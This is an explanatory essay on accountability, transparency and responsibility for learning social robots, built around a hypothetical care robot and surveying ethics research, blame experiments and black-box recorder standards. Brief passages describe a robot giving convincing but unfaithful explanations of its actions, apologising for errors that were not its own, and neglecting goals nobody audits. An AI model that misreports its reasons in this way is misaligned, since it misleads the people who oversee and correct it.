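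An observer who opens Menace's matchboxes moves, in Floridi and Sanders's terms, from a level of abstraction at which Menace is adaptive to one at which it is not, because the changes in its play no longer look like changes of rule. The comparison is limited, since a person can count the beads in a matchbox, but someone with access to every weight in a large neural network may still be unable to predict its next remark.

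Even so, people need transparency for reasons unrelated to learning. Dignum and colleagues also want openness about who pays for a robot's development and which groups had no part in its design, and these questions apply equally to a robot that never changes. Their demands also overlap, since they explain both accountability and transparency by complaining that most deep-learning algorithms of the time could not link decisions to inputs. The pairings are therefore a useful guide to where a demand is likely to be most pressing, but they don't justify dropping transparency because a robot doesn't learn, or accountability because it rarely speaks to anyone.

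### Objections to the criteria

Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, finds difficulties with the three criteria and especially with the examples. At least one example does seem to conflict with the definitions. SmartPaint changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to fracture the structure beneath it. Floridi and Sanders count it as an agent for an observer who can see both the vibrations and the electrical changes, because the paint adapts its state to the data. But adaptability is supposed to mean a change in the rules that govern changes of state. Changing state in response to vibration is ordinary interaction, like a doorbell ringing when someone presses it.

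Their definition of adaptability has a similar problem. They add that if a system's rules are part of its visible internal state, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. Yet they use Menace's visible state to show that the machine is not adaptive. Anyone applying the criterion to a robot can avoid the confusion by deciding beforehand what counts as a rule and what counts as stored data, but the criterion does not specify how to distinguish them.

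Lucas also argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the level at which Floridi and Sanders identify moral agents is too artificial and too simple. At that level, an observer can see how interactive, autonomous and adaptive something is, and an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers, one human and one artificial, through a security camera. Both respond to a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in light of past treatments. One kills the patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who can't tell which carer is human should accept both as moral agents.

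Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, had already answered a related complaint from another critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl. He replied that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that some levels serve a given purpose better than others. A child can treat his father's shoes as ships, but that won't help him if he later wants to sail to America. Floridi thus concedes that no level is right in itself, but not that every level will do. His reply is a good defence of using the criteria to describe robots. Bob, for example, wants to know whether Robin's behaviour may drift, and watching it for several weeks suits that purpose. The reply is a weaker answer to the charge of simplicity, because a level that is adequate for finding out what caused a death may leave out much of what people mean by a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave out intentions, and bring them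 in only when they ask whether an agent deserves praise or blame.

The choice of level can also serve someone's interests. Floridi and Sanders consider a level that hides the code appropriate for most modern software, because users have no access to the code. At that level, a program that learns is an agent. A company could therefore turn its robot into an agent by keeping the program and stored data secret, and turn it back by publishing them, without altering the robot. This does no harm if "agent" merely describes how the robot appears to its users, but it would be a serious problem if the company used the description to blame the robot for something the company's engineers could have foreseen.

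In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's. If a table controls the agent's behaviour and the agent cannot modify it, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A second agent can modify the whole table and has specially defined forms of learning and intentionality. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that even if this agent meets the conditions for moral agency, its designer retains strong moral responsibility.

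Floridi agrees that designers remain responsible, and that they need to take more care when their agents can learn. He doubts only that something stops being a moral agent because an observer can trace its behaviour to its designer. If it did, he argues, people might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that human beings are not moral agents either. The comparison is imperfect, because neuroscientists might trace a person's actions to mechanisms in the brain but would not find an engineer who had chosen those mechanisms. A social robot does have such an engineer, and the two sides agree that the robot's learning does not release that person from responsibility.

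In the same article, Floridi responds to Johnson and Miller, who accused him of confusing autonomy at one level of abstraction with autonomy in general. He says he claims autonomy only at a stated level, and that the real issue is whether anyone can find a better level. The reply is sound, but it limits what the criteria can establish. If someone reports that Robin is adaptive, Bob still needs to know how long they watched Robin and whether they could see the stored counts.

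## What must the robot explain, and who answers for what it does?

If the robot Robin hands Abe the wrong tablet, his son Bob will want to know how it happened. He will also want somebody to get his father treated, correct the fault and pay for any harm. Robin may be able to help explain the mistake, but it has no money and nothing to lose, so a person or a company has to deal with the rest. Explaining a mistake is separate from accepting responsibility for it, and either can happen without the other.

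### From values to actions

Dignum and colleagues want a social robot to explain its actions by relating them to values. In their method, the robot's designers draw a tree that links each value to the norms that express it in a particular setting, and each norm to goals the robot can pursue. For Robin, the values are freedom of choice, health and security. One branch might lead from health to the norm that Abe follows his doctor's diet plan, and then to the goal of ordering only food the plan allows. Another might lead from freedom of choice to the norm that Abe decides how to spend his evenings, and then to the goal of turning on the television when he asks.

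Designers translate abstract values into goals they can program, and anyone can trace a goal back to the reason for it. Dignum described both directions in 2017, writing that designers adopt a goal for the sake of a norm and that achieving the goal counts as fulfilling the norm in that context. In practice, though, achieving the goal may not fulfil the norm. If Robin orders a salad and Abe throws it away, Robin has achieved its goal but Abe has not followed his diet.

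The tree for Robin is much simpler than a real one would be. Dignum and colleagues expect most norms to support some values and work against others. For example, a norm requiring Robin to tell Bob whenever Abe refuses a tablet would protect Abe's health but reduce his freedom of choice.

They also suggest structuring explanations as a tree, in which each node explains the nodes below it and contains a piece of reasoning that is a black box to the rest of the tree. Developers could then use the same form of explanation for a logic-based planner and a neural network. But the black boxes limit what the explanation covers. If Robin mistakes one tablet for another, it can correctly explain that a tablet was due and that the care plan requires it, but this doesn't explain the mistake. Bob needs to know what Robin's camera recorded and how the software identified the tablet, so he depends on the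 robot's records as well as its values.

### Three versions of Robin

When two branches of the tree call for different actions, Robin needs a way to choose. Dignum and colleagues rank the values differently for each of three kinds of robot. The Friendly robot is meant to satisfy the user's wishes, the Healthy robot to enforce a healthy lifestyle, and the Servant robot to obey the caregiver.

| Robot | Ranking, highest first | Pizza against the diet plan | Television on request | Prescribed walk on an icy morning |
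|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Freedom of choice, health, security | Orders it | Turns it on | Leaves it to Abe |
| Healthy | Health, security, freedom of choice | Declines | Turns it on | Encourages it |
| Servant | Security, health, freedom of choice | Declines | Turns it on | Advises against it |

Abe's request for a pizza creates a conflict between freedom of choice and health. Security isn't involved, so each robot's decision depends only on how it ranks the other two values. Only the Friendly robot ranks freedom of choice above health, so it is the only one that orders the pizza.

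Dignum and colleagues point out that the Healthy robot will still turn on the television, because a robot can act on a low-ranked value as long as no higher-ranked value conflicts with it. The same reasoning applies to the Servant robot, which also ranks freedom of choice last, and the Friendly robot has even less reason to refuse.

Neither request distinguishes the Healthy robot from the Servant robot, because the two respond differently only when health and security conflict. For example, if Abe's doctor has prescribed a daily walk and the path is icy, the Healthy robot would encourage him to go, the Servant robot would advise him to stay in, and the Friendly robot would leave the decision to him.

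Each robot could explain its decision by referring to how it ranks its values. The Friendly robot could tell Bob that his father asked for a pizza, that the diet plan advised against it, and that it puts Abe's choice before his health. The Healthy robot could tell Abe that his plan rules out pizza and that it puts his health first. The Servant robot could give Abe almost the same explanation. Mentioning security, its highest value, would only confuse him, because security did not affect the decision about the pizza. Both could usefully add what would have changed the decision, such as a different dish or a new diet plan. For the television, all three need only say that Abe asked for it and that they found no objection.

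### What a ranking leaves undecided

A fixed ranking of values doesn't account for how much is at stake. The Friendly robot would order a dish that Abe is allergic to, because it ranks freedom of choice above health however great the danger. The Healthy robot would refuse him a slice of pizza on his birthday. Designers could add exceptions, such as putting health first whenever a meal threatens Abe's life, but they would then be weighing the values as well as ranking them.

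The ranking of values also applies only to conflicts that Robin detects. Suppose Abe asks for the television at three in the morning. If the designers included a norm about sleep, the Healthy robot detects a conflict and should decline. If they forgot it, all three robots turn the television on, and each can truthfully explain that it found no objection. The ranking also doesn't help when the same value supports both choices. If Abe has eaten nothing all day and wants only pizza, his health is a reason both to keep to the diet and to let him eat the pizza.

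The Servant robot puts security first, which can conflict with what Bob wants. If Bob phones to say that his father may have a pizza for once, the robot still ranks health above freedom of choice, so it declines unless it treats the call as a change to the diet plan.

Somebody also has to choose the ranking. Dignum and colleagues propose a group discussion in which participants list the values that each alternative promotes or harms, explain their reasons and then rank the alternatives again. They concede that taking part does not guarantee a morally acceptable result. For example, Abe could take part with Bob, the doctor and the manufacturer and still lose the vote on what he may eat in his own home.

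Robin can therefore explain its decision only as far as the ranking. If Abe asks why his health comes before his own choice, Robin may be able to report who set the order, but only those people can defend it. Dignum claims that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible when a machine picks at random because every option is wrong. But someone would still have decided to let Robin choose Abe's supper at random, and that person would have to defend the decision to Abe.

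### The source of an act and the people responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that an artificial agent is accountable for what it does but not responsible for it, and they use a search-and-rescue dog as an example. A dog that finds a missing person is the source of a good act, even though the search is a game to the dog and it deserves no moral credit. In the same way, Robin would be the accountable source of a wrong dose, but blaming it would be ridiculous. The sensible response is to re-engineer it, which is not a punishment.

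This lets people say that a robot has done harm, and start to correct it, before they have found anyone at fault. Floridi and Sanders propose a test in which an agent is morally good if its actions keep some observable quantity within an agreed limit. In their example of a hospital thermostat, the quantity is the gap between how well the patients are and how well they should be. People have to agree on the limit, so the test still depends partly on their moral judgement.

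Dignum and colleagues reserve responsibility for people and companies because they regard robots as artefacts. They argue that handing control to a machine does not transfer responsibility or liability to it. They ask who is liable if a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, and list the hardware builder, the software builder, the authorities that allowed the car on the road and the owner who adjusted its settings, but don't choose between them. For Robin, a similar list would include the camera maker, the company that wrote the program, whoever ranked the values, and Bob if he changed the ranking.

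The two positions use "accountable" differently, though neither blames Robin. A silent robot that hands over the wrong tablet is fully accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because it is the source of the act, but hardly accountable in Dignum and colleagues' sense, because it cannot explain itself. If a company called Robin accountable in an incident report without saying in which sense, Bob might think the company had identified who would put things right.

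"Responsible" is also ambiguous. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, distinguish a forward-looking sense, in which someone has the job of doing something, from a backward-looking sense, in which they helped cause its failure. Bob may have had the job of filling the pillbox without causing the mistake. Even if he did cause it, he may not deserve blame, for instance if the pharmacy gave him mislabelled tablets.

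### The responsibility gap

If the robot learns, there might be no one responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that it is unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not sufficiently control. To be responsible, a person has to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual how it will behave, and by using it as instructed takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

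A learning machine can change its behavior after its manual is printed. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether anyone can justly be blamed, since the parents did not tell it to gallop and the manufacturer did not program it to.

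He gives several reasons why the designers of such machines lose control. They can read and correct the rules in an ordinary program, but they cannot read what a neural network has learned in the same way. A robot that learns by trial and error in use has to be free to make errors, so its designers cannot remove them all beforehand. The robot also acts where its designers cannot see it, and they may hear about a fault only much later. Even if it is proven that the robot will eventually perform well on average, it could still make a harmful mistake before then.

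Matthias's argument works better against blaming designers for a particular action they could not have predicted than against blaming them for letting the robot learn that kind of action. The manufacturer of a toy robot dog may not foresee that it will gallop, but it can foresee that a robot free to change its walk might run into a child, and it can limit the robot's speed. Matthias admits in a footnote that the maker of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He adds that there may be no safe alternative, since society needs learning machines for complex tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration, but this reason is much less convincing for a toy dog.

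Suppose Robin learns that Abe accepts tablets more readily before lunch and moves his midday dose forward, although he has to take it with food. Nobody chose the new time, but the company chose to let Robin learn when to give medicines as well as when to play songs, and it could have fixed the medicine times. It can answer for that decision even if it could not have predicted the result. This argument will not cover every case, because a robot with a large neural network may cause harm that no careful designer would have thought to prevent.

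*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias's own example of a Mars vehicle lends this some support. A technician on Earth is steering the vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society pays through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. Insurance could also pay for Abe's treatment without anyone deciding who was at fault. But Abe might still feel that somebody owes him an explanation or an apology, which an insurer cannot give.

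In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from the problem he described in 2004, when he argued that nobody had enough control to be responsible, because a powerful company may have control and still escape the consequences.

### Control that someone can answer for

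Another reply is to design the robot and the work around it so that people keep enough control to be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) connect the responsibility gap with this idea, which philosophers call meaningful human control. A stop button alone would not provide it, because Bob would press it only if he knew that something was wrong.

Matthias's conditions for responsibility are knowledge and a free choice between alternatives. In Robin's case, Bob knows his father's doses and can cancel a handover, but he may not know that Robin has moved the midday tablet. The company knows how Robin learns, but not that Abe has started eating late. The doctor knows that the tablet needs food, but may never have heard of Robin's schedule. Together they know enough to prevent the mistake, but none of them has both the knowledge and the opportunity to do so.

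The company could change this by having Robin propose a new time and wait for Bob to accept it. Robin would need to tell him that the tablet goes with food, because without that information, moving a reminder by 20 minutes looks harmless. Bob would then have a real choice, and it would be fairer to expect him to answer for it. But if the company sent him 40 proposals a day, he would probably accept most of them without reading, and the company would have moved the responsibility to Bob without giving him much control. Dignum and colleagues conclude that robots are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". This would be wrong as a description of Bob's position, although it might be a reasonable aim for the company's designers.

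### Whom people blame

People form their own opinions about who is to blame for a robot's mistake, regardless of who ought to answer for it. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, started from observations of a hospital delivery robot, then ran an experiment that combined two levels of autonomy with two levels of transparency, which here meant only whether the robot explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame. When the robot explained itself, they put less blame on the other people involved, and this effect was stronger when the robot was more autonomous.

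An explanation can affect whom people blame as well as what they understand. If Robin tells Abe that it brought his tablet late because a sensor failed, Abe may stop blaming Bob. That is fair if the sensor broke on its own, but not if Bob had switched it off.

Later work also found that people blame a robot more when it is autonomous. According to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved in workplace safety*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan gave 164 people stories about human–robot teams that failed at work. The participants assigned blame to the worker, the robot or the surroundings. Participants typically blamed the worker when the worker operated the robot. When the robot was autonomous and the worker only monitored it, they usually blamed the robot, according to NC State, the researchers' university. Gillan's team asks whether employers would want a robot that makes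 it harder to hold their employees accountable.

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested their suspicion that people blame a machine because they think it can know that it is taking a risk. Their 347 participants considered an AI system, described as more or less sophisticated, that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame participants shifted to it from its user. Blame may therefore depend on more than operational autonomy, and a robot that merely talks as if it understood the danger might attract the same blame.

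The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Joo in which people blamed an AI system more when they thought it had a human-like mind. In some of the experiments, the AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby. The company's blame fell when participants had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. If people have only 100 points of blame to distribute, giving more to the robot leaves less for everyone else, so their answers cannot show that they think the company has done less wrong.

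In an experiment at the University of Washington, a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted participants' scores in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. The university's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that 65% said in interviews afterwards that the robot was at least partly to blame. Their anger would not have got them the money; they would have needed to complain to the people running the experiment.

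A robot can encourage such misplaced blame by accepting it. In an experiment by van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 60 people played a cooperative game with a humanoid robot that blamed either itself or the person for a failure, correctly or incorrectly. People rated the robot more favourably when it blamed itself, perhaps especially when the failure wasn't its fault. A manufacturer might therefore be tempted to program Robin to apologise for everything. If Robin apologised for a dose that the company had entered wrongly, Abe might like it better and Bob would be less likely to look for the error.

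### Robots that give accounts

Cranefield and Oren think robots and other software could do more than explain themselves, and want these systems to take part in accountability. They treat accountability as a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone with the right to ask for it. Researchers disagree widely about what the term means. A review cited by Cranefield and Oren found 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations.

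They adopt a three-phase account of the process. If Robin has given Abe the wrong tablet, it first reports what it did and what information it used. Bob then questions the report, perhaps by asking why Robin didn't check the label, and Robin answers. Finally, Bob reaches a judgement and decides what should follow. Possible remedies include correcting the error, compensating the person harmed, sanctioning those responsible and preventing a repetition. Robin could explain its action and follow a new instruction to check labels, but it could not compensate Abe. Parts of the process therefore still need a person or a company.

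Cranefield and Oren illustrate the idea with an invented earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow this only when its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and orders the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician, so a new rule requires this.

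In this scenario, a robot's answers lead to better rules, and a person also has to account for a bad decision. But the scenario is fictional, and its robots always know and honestly report why they acted. A robot that uses a language model to explain its actions might give an equally convincing answer that had little to do with why it acted.

People who know that they may have to justify themselves tend to take fewer risks and become more cautious about change. Cranefield and Oren expect software that can reason about accountability to avoid these problems. They also expect it to put more effort into the goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions, but it could then neglect its other goals. If Bob asks Robin only about tablets, Robin might deliver them all on time but spend less time talking to Abe. Bob would have to notice this himself, because Robin has to account for its actions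 only when somebody asks.

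## Why does a robot that learns need an open program and open data?

A robot that learns in use can change its behaviour while its program stays the same, because its behaviour also depends on its learned state, the stored values that experience has changed. Those values depend on the data that produced them, so anyone who has to predict, explain or correct the robot needs the program, the learned state and the data.

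### One program in two houses

Suppose a company sells two copies of Robin that run the same program. Once a day, each copy reminds its user to do some exercises. It first tries eight o'clock ten times and ten o'clock ten times, then chooses the hour with the higher acceptance rate. In house A, Robin records six acceptances at eight and nine at ten, so it settles on ten o'clock. In house B, where Abe lives, the figures are reversed and Robin settles on eight, so the two robots behave differently even though their programs are identical.

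A developer who has only the program knows the rule Robin uses to choose the hour of a reminder, but can't predict which hour it will choose. With the stored counts as well, the developer can predict the hour but still can't explain why Abe seems to prefer eight o'clock. The explanation is in the logs, which record that Abe's son Bob answered half the reminders. Bob visits before work and says yes at eight to keep Robin quiet. At ten, the reminder sometimes reaches his phone at the office, and he dismisses it.

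| Hour in house B | Abe accepted | Bob accepted | Robin's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight o'clock | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 10 |
| Ten o'clock | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 10 |

Abe himself accepted 67% of the reminders he answered at eight and 86% of those he answered at ten. If Robin had counted only Abe's answers, it would have chosen ten. Someone reading the program closely might notice that it doesn't check who is answering, but they could not discover from the program that Bob had been answering.

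People can also use the log to judge whether Robin had enough evidence to choose. If the 15 acceptances and five refusals had fallen at random between the two hours, a gap of three or more acceptances would still appear about 30% of the time. Abe's own ten answers are even weaker evidence.

The mistake can also last a long time. Once Robin gives the reminder only at eight, it learns nothing more about ten o'clock, so the rate for that time stays at 60%. Abe would have to refuse six times in a row before the rate at eight fell below 60%. Bob could correct the robot much sooner by removing his own answers from the counts, but only if the log records who gave each answer.

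### Changes that users may not notice

People who live with a robot can't be relied on to notice that it has learned something. In *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020) tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot that played a toddler while participants looked after it. The robot's program kept a "comfort" value, which rose when the robot detected a face or a touch and fell when nobody interacted with it. If the value fell too low, the robot asked for attention. In the adaptive version, the robot then also made its comfort fall more slowly. Two such changes increased the time it could be left alone from a minute and a half to seven and a half minutes.

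The study compared an adaptive version of the robot with one that was the same except that its rates stayed fixed. Each of the 26 participants spent 12 minutes with each version, and half met the adaptive one first. 27% said they had noticed no difference. Another 46% found the robot more interactive in the second session, but only half of these people had the adaptive version in that session, so they were probably not detecting the adaptation. Participants felt closer to the robot over time, whichever version they had.

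There may have been little to notice, because the robot reached one of its limits only 1.42 times per session on average. Bob, who sees Robin for months, has a better chance of noticing. Still, a learned fault could go unreported for a long time if the company relies on users to report it.

The iCub paper also shows how hard it is to reproduce a learning robot from a description. It states that the robot's comfort is initially multiplied by 0.998 at each step when nobody is there, and that adaptation adds 0.005 to this figure. The result is 1.003, which would make comfort rise while the robot was alone. This may be a misprint, or the software may have had a limit that the paper omits. Either way, someone who rebuilt the robot from the printed values would get one that behaved differently, and would need the original program and the recorded values to find out why.

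### What developers would have to disclose

Dignum and colleagues turn their demand for transparency into questions for developers about data, processes and stakeholders.

The questions about data cover what data the developers used to train the robot, how old it is, who collected it and where, and how they update it. Developers should also explain which user data the robot draws on during interaction, how it deals with errors, gaps and inconsistencies, who can access the data, and whether other researchers can use it to repeat the work. The question about errors is the most useful one for Robin's reminders, because a developer who tried to answer it might have asked what happens when somebody other than Abe responds.

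The questions about processes cover which assumptions shaped the design and how the team settled disagreements, for instance by majority vote or by giving someone a veto. Robin's developers assumed that the person who answers is the person who needs the exercise. They may never have written this down, because it was always true in their laboratory. Under stakeholders, developers should disclose who made the design choices and who tested the prototypes, including whether the testers were volunteers, paid or forced to take part. A test with users who lived alone would not have exposed the problem with Bob.

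A company can answer most of these questions once, when it releases the robot, and none of them is directly about what the robot learns afterwards. For a robot that keeps learning, somebody would have to update the answers about data periodically, and separately for each house.

A robot's program can be open without every user having to study it. Dignum and colleagues compare a robot with a car, whose driver trusts the government's certification without understanding the engine. Auditors could certify a robot's algorithm in the same way. The comparison works less well for a robot that learns, because Robin may change much more after its inspection than an engine does. A certificate would have to cover the limits on what Robin can learn, or expire when its learned state had changed enough.

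However, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that transparency can conflict with security. For example, publishing the details of how Robin unlocks the front door would help burglars as well as auditors. A company can let an auditor inspect such details without making them public.

### Versions, logs and black boxes

To reproduce one of Robin's decisions, a developer has to restore the robot to its state at the time. The company can allow this by saving a dated copy of the program and the learned state whenever either changes, and by logging what the robot sensed and did in between. The learned state is only a few counts for the reminder rule, but it may be a very large file for a neural network, so frequent copies take more storage. If the robot chooses partly at random, as the matchbox machine does, the log must also include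 the random draws.

Saved versions also let the company restore an earlier state if learning goes wrong. In house B this would help only briefly, because Robin would learn the same mistake again unless it stopped counting Bob's answers.

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose a recorder for investigating accidents, like the ones larger aircraft have carried since 1958. Their ethical black box is a device or software that securely stores timestamped records of what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, what the motors did, and what the robot decided, ideally with reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. They also suggest using the records to let a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but concede in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule,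 because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

The draft standard specifies three kinds of record. One identifies the robot and gives the name and contact details of the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of records in the box and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest, which fill most of the space, describe the robot's operation. When the box is full, new operational records replace the oldest ones.

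This design works better for investigating an accident than a learned habit. If Robin runs into Abe, the last few minutes probably matter most, and the box will still have a record of them. But if Robin learned in March to give reminders at eight o'clock, the box may have overwritten the evidence by the summer, leaving the counts but no record of how they arose.

Some information that an investigator of a learning robot would want is also optional in the draft, including the robot's version number and the field for a decision and its reason. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an earlier proposal, had said that the box should record the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. The draft has no field for the learned state or for who was speaking. A manufacturer could put both in the draft's spare fields, but a recorder could comply with the draft without containing either.

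Investigators need to talk to people as well as read logs. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal in which volunteers acted out an accident with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that one of them was wearing. Other volunteers interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then had to work out from this testimony and the black-box data what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A staged accident can't prove that investigators would find the cause of a real one, but combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense. If Robin's log recorded only "yes", an investigator could still ask Bob whether he had said it.

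### Transparency for different people

An investigator can use a log that would be useless to Abe. The standard IEEE 7001-2021, from a professional body that sets technical standards for engineers, therefore grades transparency separately for different groups. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review written while the standard was being drafted, lists these groups as users, certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and the general public. According to *IEEE P7001*, an article about the draft, the scale for each group runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most achievable. Each level above 0 is a requirement that an assessor can test. The drafters reasoned that nobody can measure transparency like energy consumption, but an assessor can test whether a manual is available or whether an investigator can reconstruct a timeline of events.

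Robin might score well for investigators because it has a detailed recorder, but badly for users because its manual is incomprehensible. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. A company can use the standard to assess a finished robot or, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, to specify how transparent a robot must be before it is built. The second use matters more for robots that learn, because no one can inspect records that a robot never made.

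The standard's definition of transparency changed before publication. The early version, quoted in the review, required that someone be able to discover how and why the system acted as it did. The published version, quoted in the 2022 work on ethics assurance, defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. An encrypted log that only the manufacturer's engineers could decode might meet the early definition, but the published one requires that the information reach a stakeholder.

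Users need less detail than developers. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that too much transparency can overwhelm people, and recommend simple explanations for users and fuller ones for developers. Robin could tell Abe, "I remind you at eight because you usually say yes then." In house B this explanation would be wrong, but Abe could correct it by saying, "That was Bob." A sentence about what Robin had inferred would help him more than access to the whole program.

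Such explanations may also improve what the robot learns. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, found that one reason researchers study explainable robots is to help the people who teach the robots. A teacher who can see what the robot knows, and where it is unsure, can choose more informative examples. Bob has been teaching Robin every morning without realising it, and if he knew, he might let his father answer.

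### Does seeing the decisions help?

Even designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them, according to Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson in *Robot transparency*. In *Improving robot transparency* (2017), the same researchers tested whether a simplified live display of a robot's decision-making helped people who knew nothing about the robot. Some participants watched a video of the robot online, and others watched it directly. In both settings, observers understood the robot's behaviour substantially better when they had the display.

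A robot in somebody's home may not have a convenient screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud instead, and in their first experiments this improved people's understanding of the robot about as much as the display had. The muttering might become tiresome in Abe's living room, though he could perhaps ask Robin to mutter only when something puzzled him.

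The muttering robot followed a reactive plan, in which people write the possible behaviours and the conditions that trigger them. Its decisions therefore had names that it could announce. A large neural network has no such list of named steps. A display of its weights would be accurate but useless to most observers, and someone would have to decide what to leave out of a simpler one. These experiments are good evidence for showing people a robot's plan when it has one, but much weaker evidence that developers can make any learning robot understandable.

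Seeing a robot's plan also seems to help people give it instructions. In an experiment on household tasks such as setting a table, *SHRIMP* (2026) compared a system that hid the robot's sequence of movements with one that displayed it and let people edit it. Participants rated the second system as significantly more transparent, and 19 of them said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. Some compared the steps with what they had meant, then reworded their instructions. Being able to edit the sequence, as well as see it, may explain part of the difference in ratings.

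The ratings measured how transparent the system seemed, which may differ from how well people understood it. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), which developed a questionnaire on perceived transparency, found that designers can't assume that what they build in directly matches what users perceive. For example, making a robot more predictable affected more than how predictable people thought it was. A harder test would ask people to predict the robot's next action. Abe might find Robin perfectly transparent without knowing that six refusals would move his exercises to ten o'clock.

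### Bias that openness leaves in place

Inspecting a biased robot does not make it less biased. Dignum and colleagues state that a transparent algorithm will still reproduce the bias in its data. They think developers serve transparency better by managing the whole learning process well than by only exposing the algorithm. Seaborn (2024), in *Bots against Bias*, adds that designers build bias into social robots whether or not they know it, so a company's honest account of its design may omit biases it has not noticed.

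Some of the bias may come from parts that the robot's maker did not build. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) point to the software that interprets faces, gaze and speech, which developers often treat as neutral. Suppose Robin's speech recogniser works badly with quiet, elderly voices and misses some of Abe's replies. If the program treats silence as a refusal, the log will contain refusals that never happened, and an auditor who trusted it would conclude that Abe disliked exercise.

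Andriella and colleagues distinguish three ways a robot's behaviour can come to suit a person. In customisation, the user chooses a setting, such as the robot's voice. In adaptation, the robot responds to its situation, for example by speaking more quietly in a quiet room, without necessarily modelling any individual. In personalisation, the robot builds a model of one person and updates it over time. Openness is more important for personalisation because users may know nothing about a model the robot has inferred from their behaviour, whereas they know about the settings they chose.

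A personalised robot can also produce data that seem to confirm its own mistakes. If Robin wrongly concludes after two bad afternoons that Abe can manage only easy memory games, and stops offering hard ones, each success at an easy game will seem to confirm that conclusion. Andriella and colleagues argue that such a system will look successful by its own measures, because it predicts the user accurately and grows more confident. They recommend outside audits, and robots that keep trying alternatives to check whether their model of the user is still right. Robots should introduce these alternatives gradually to people who find surprises distressing, such as some autistic children.

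These recommendations come from the literature and from workshops that included debates among sixteen experts, rather than from an experiment with an audited robot. But the mechanism is plausible, and the reminder rule is a simple example, since Robin stops collecting evidence about an hour once it rejects it. If Robin tried ten o'clock once a week, Abe would get an occasional inconvenient reminder, but Robin could discover its mistake.

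An auditor may be able to find a bias in a large network without being able to explain it from the weights. With a saved copy of the robot's learned state, the auditor can run the same request in an old voice and a young one and compare the results to see whether the robot treats them differently. A written description of the learned state is not enough to run such tests.

### The privacy of the log

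An auditor would need the sound recording as well as Robin's interpretation of it to check whether Robin missed Abe's "yes". The draft standard for the ethical black box has optional fields for sound clips and camera images. A box that used them would provide very good evidence after an accident, but it would also record Abe's home life. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed the privacy of such data as a research topic, along with how often the box should record and how much time it should cover.

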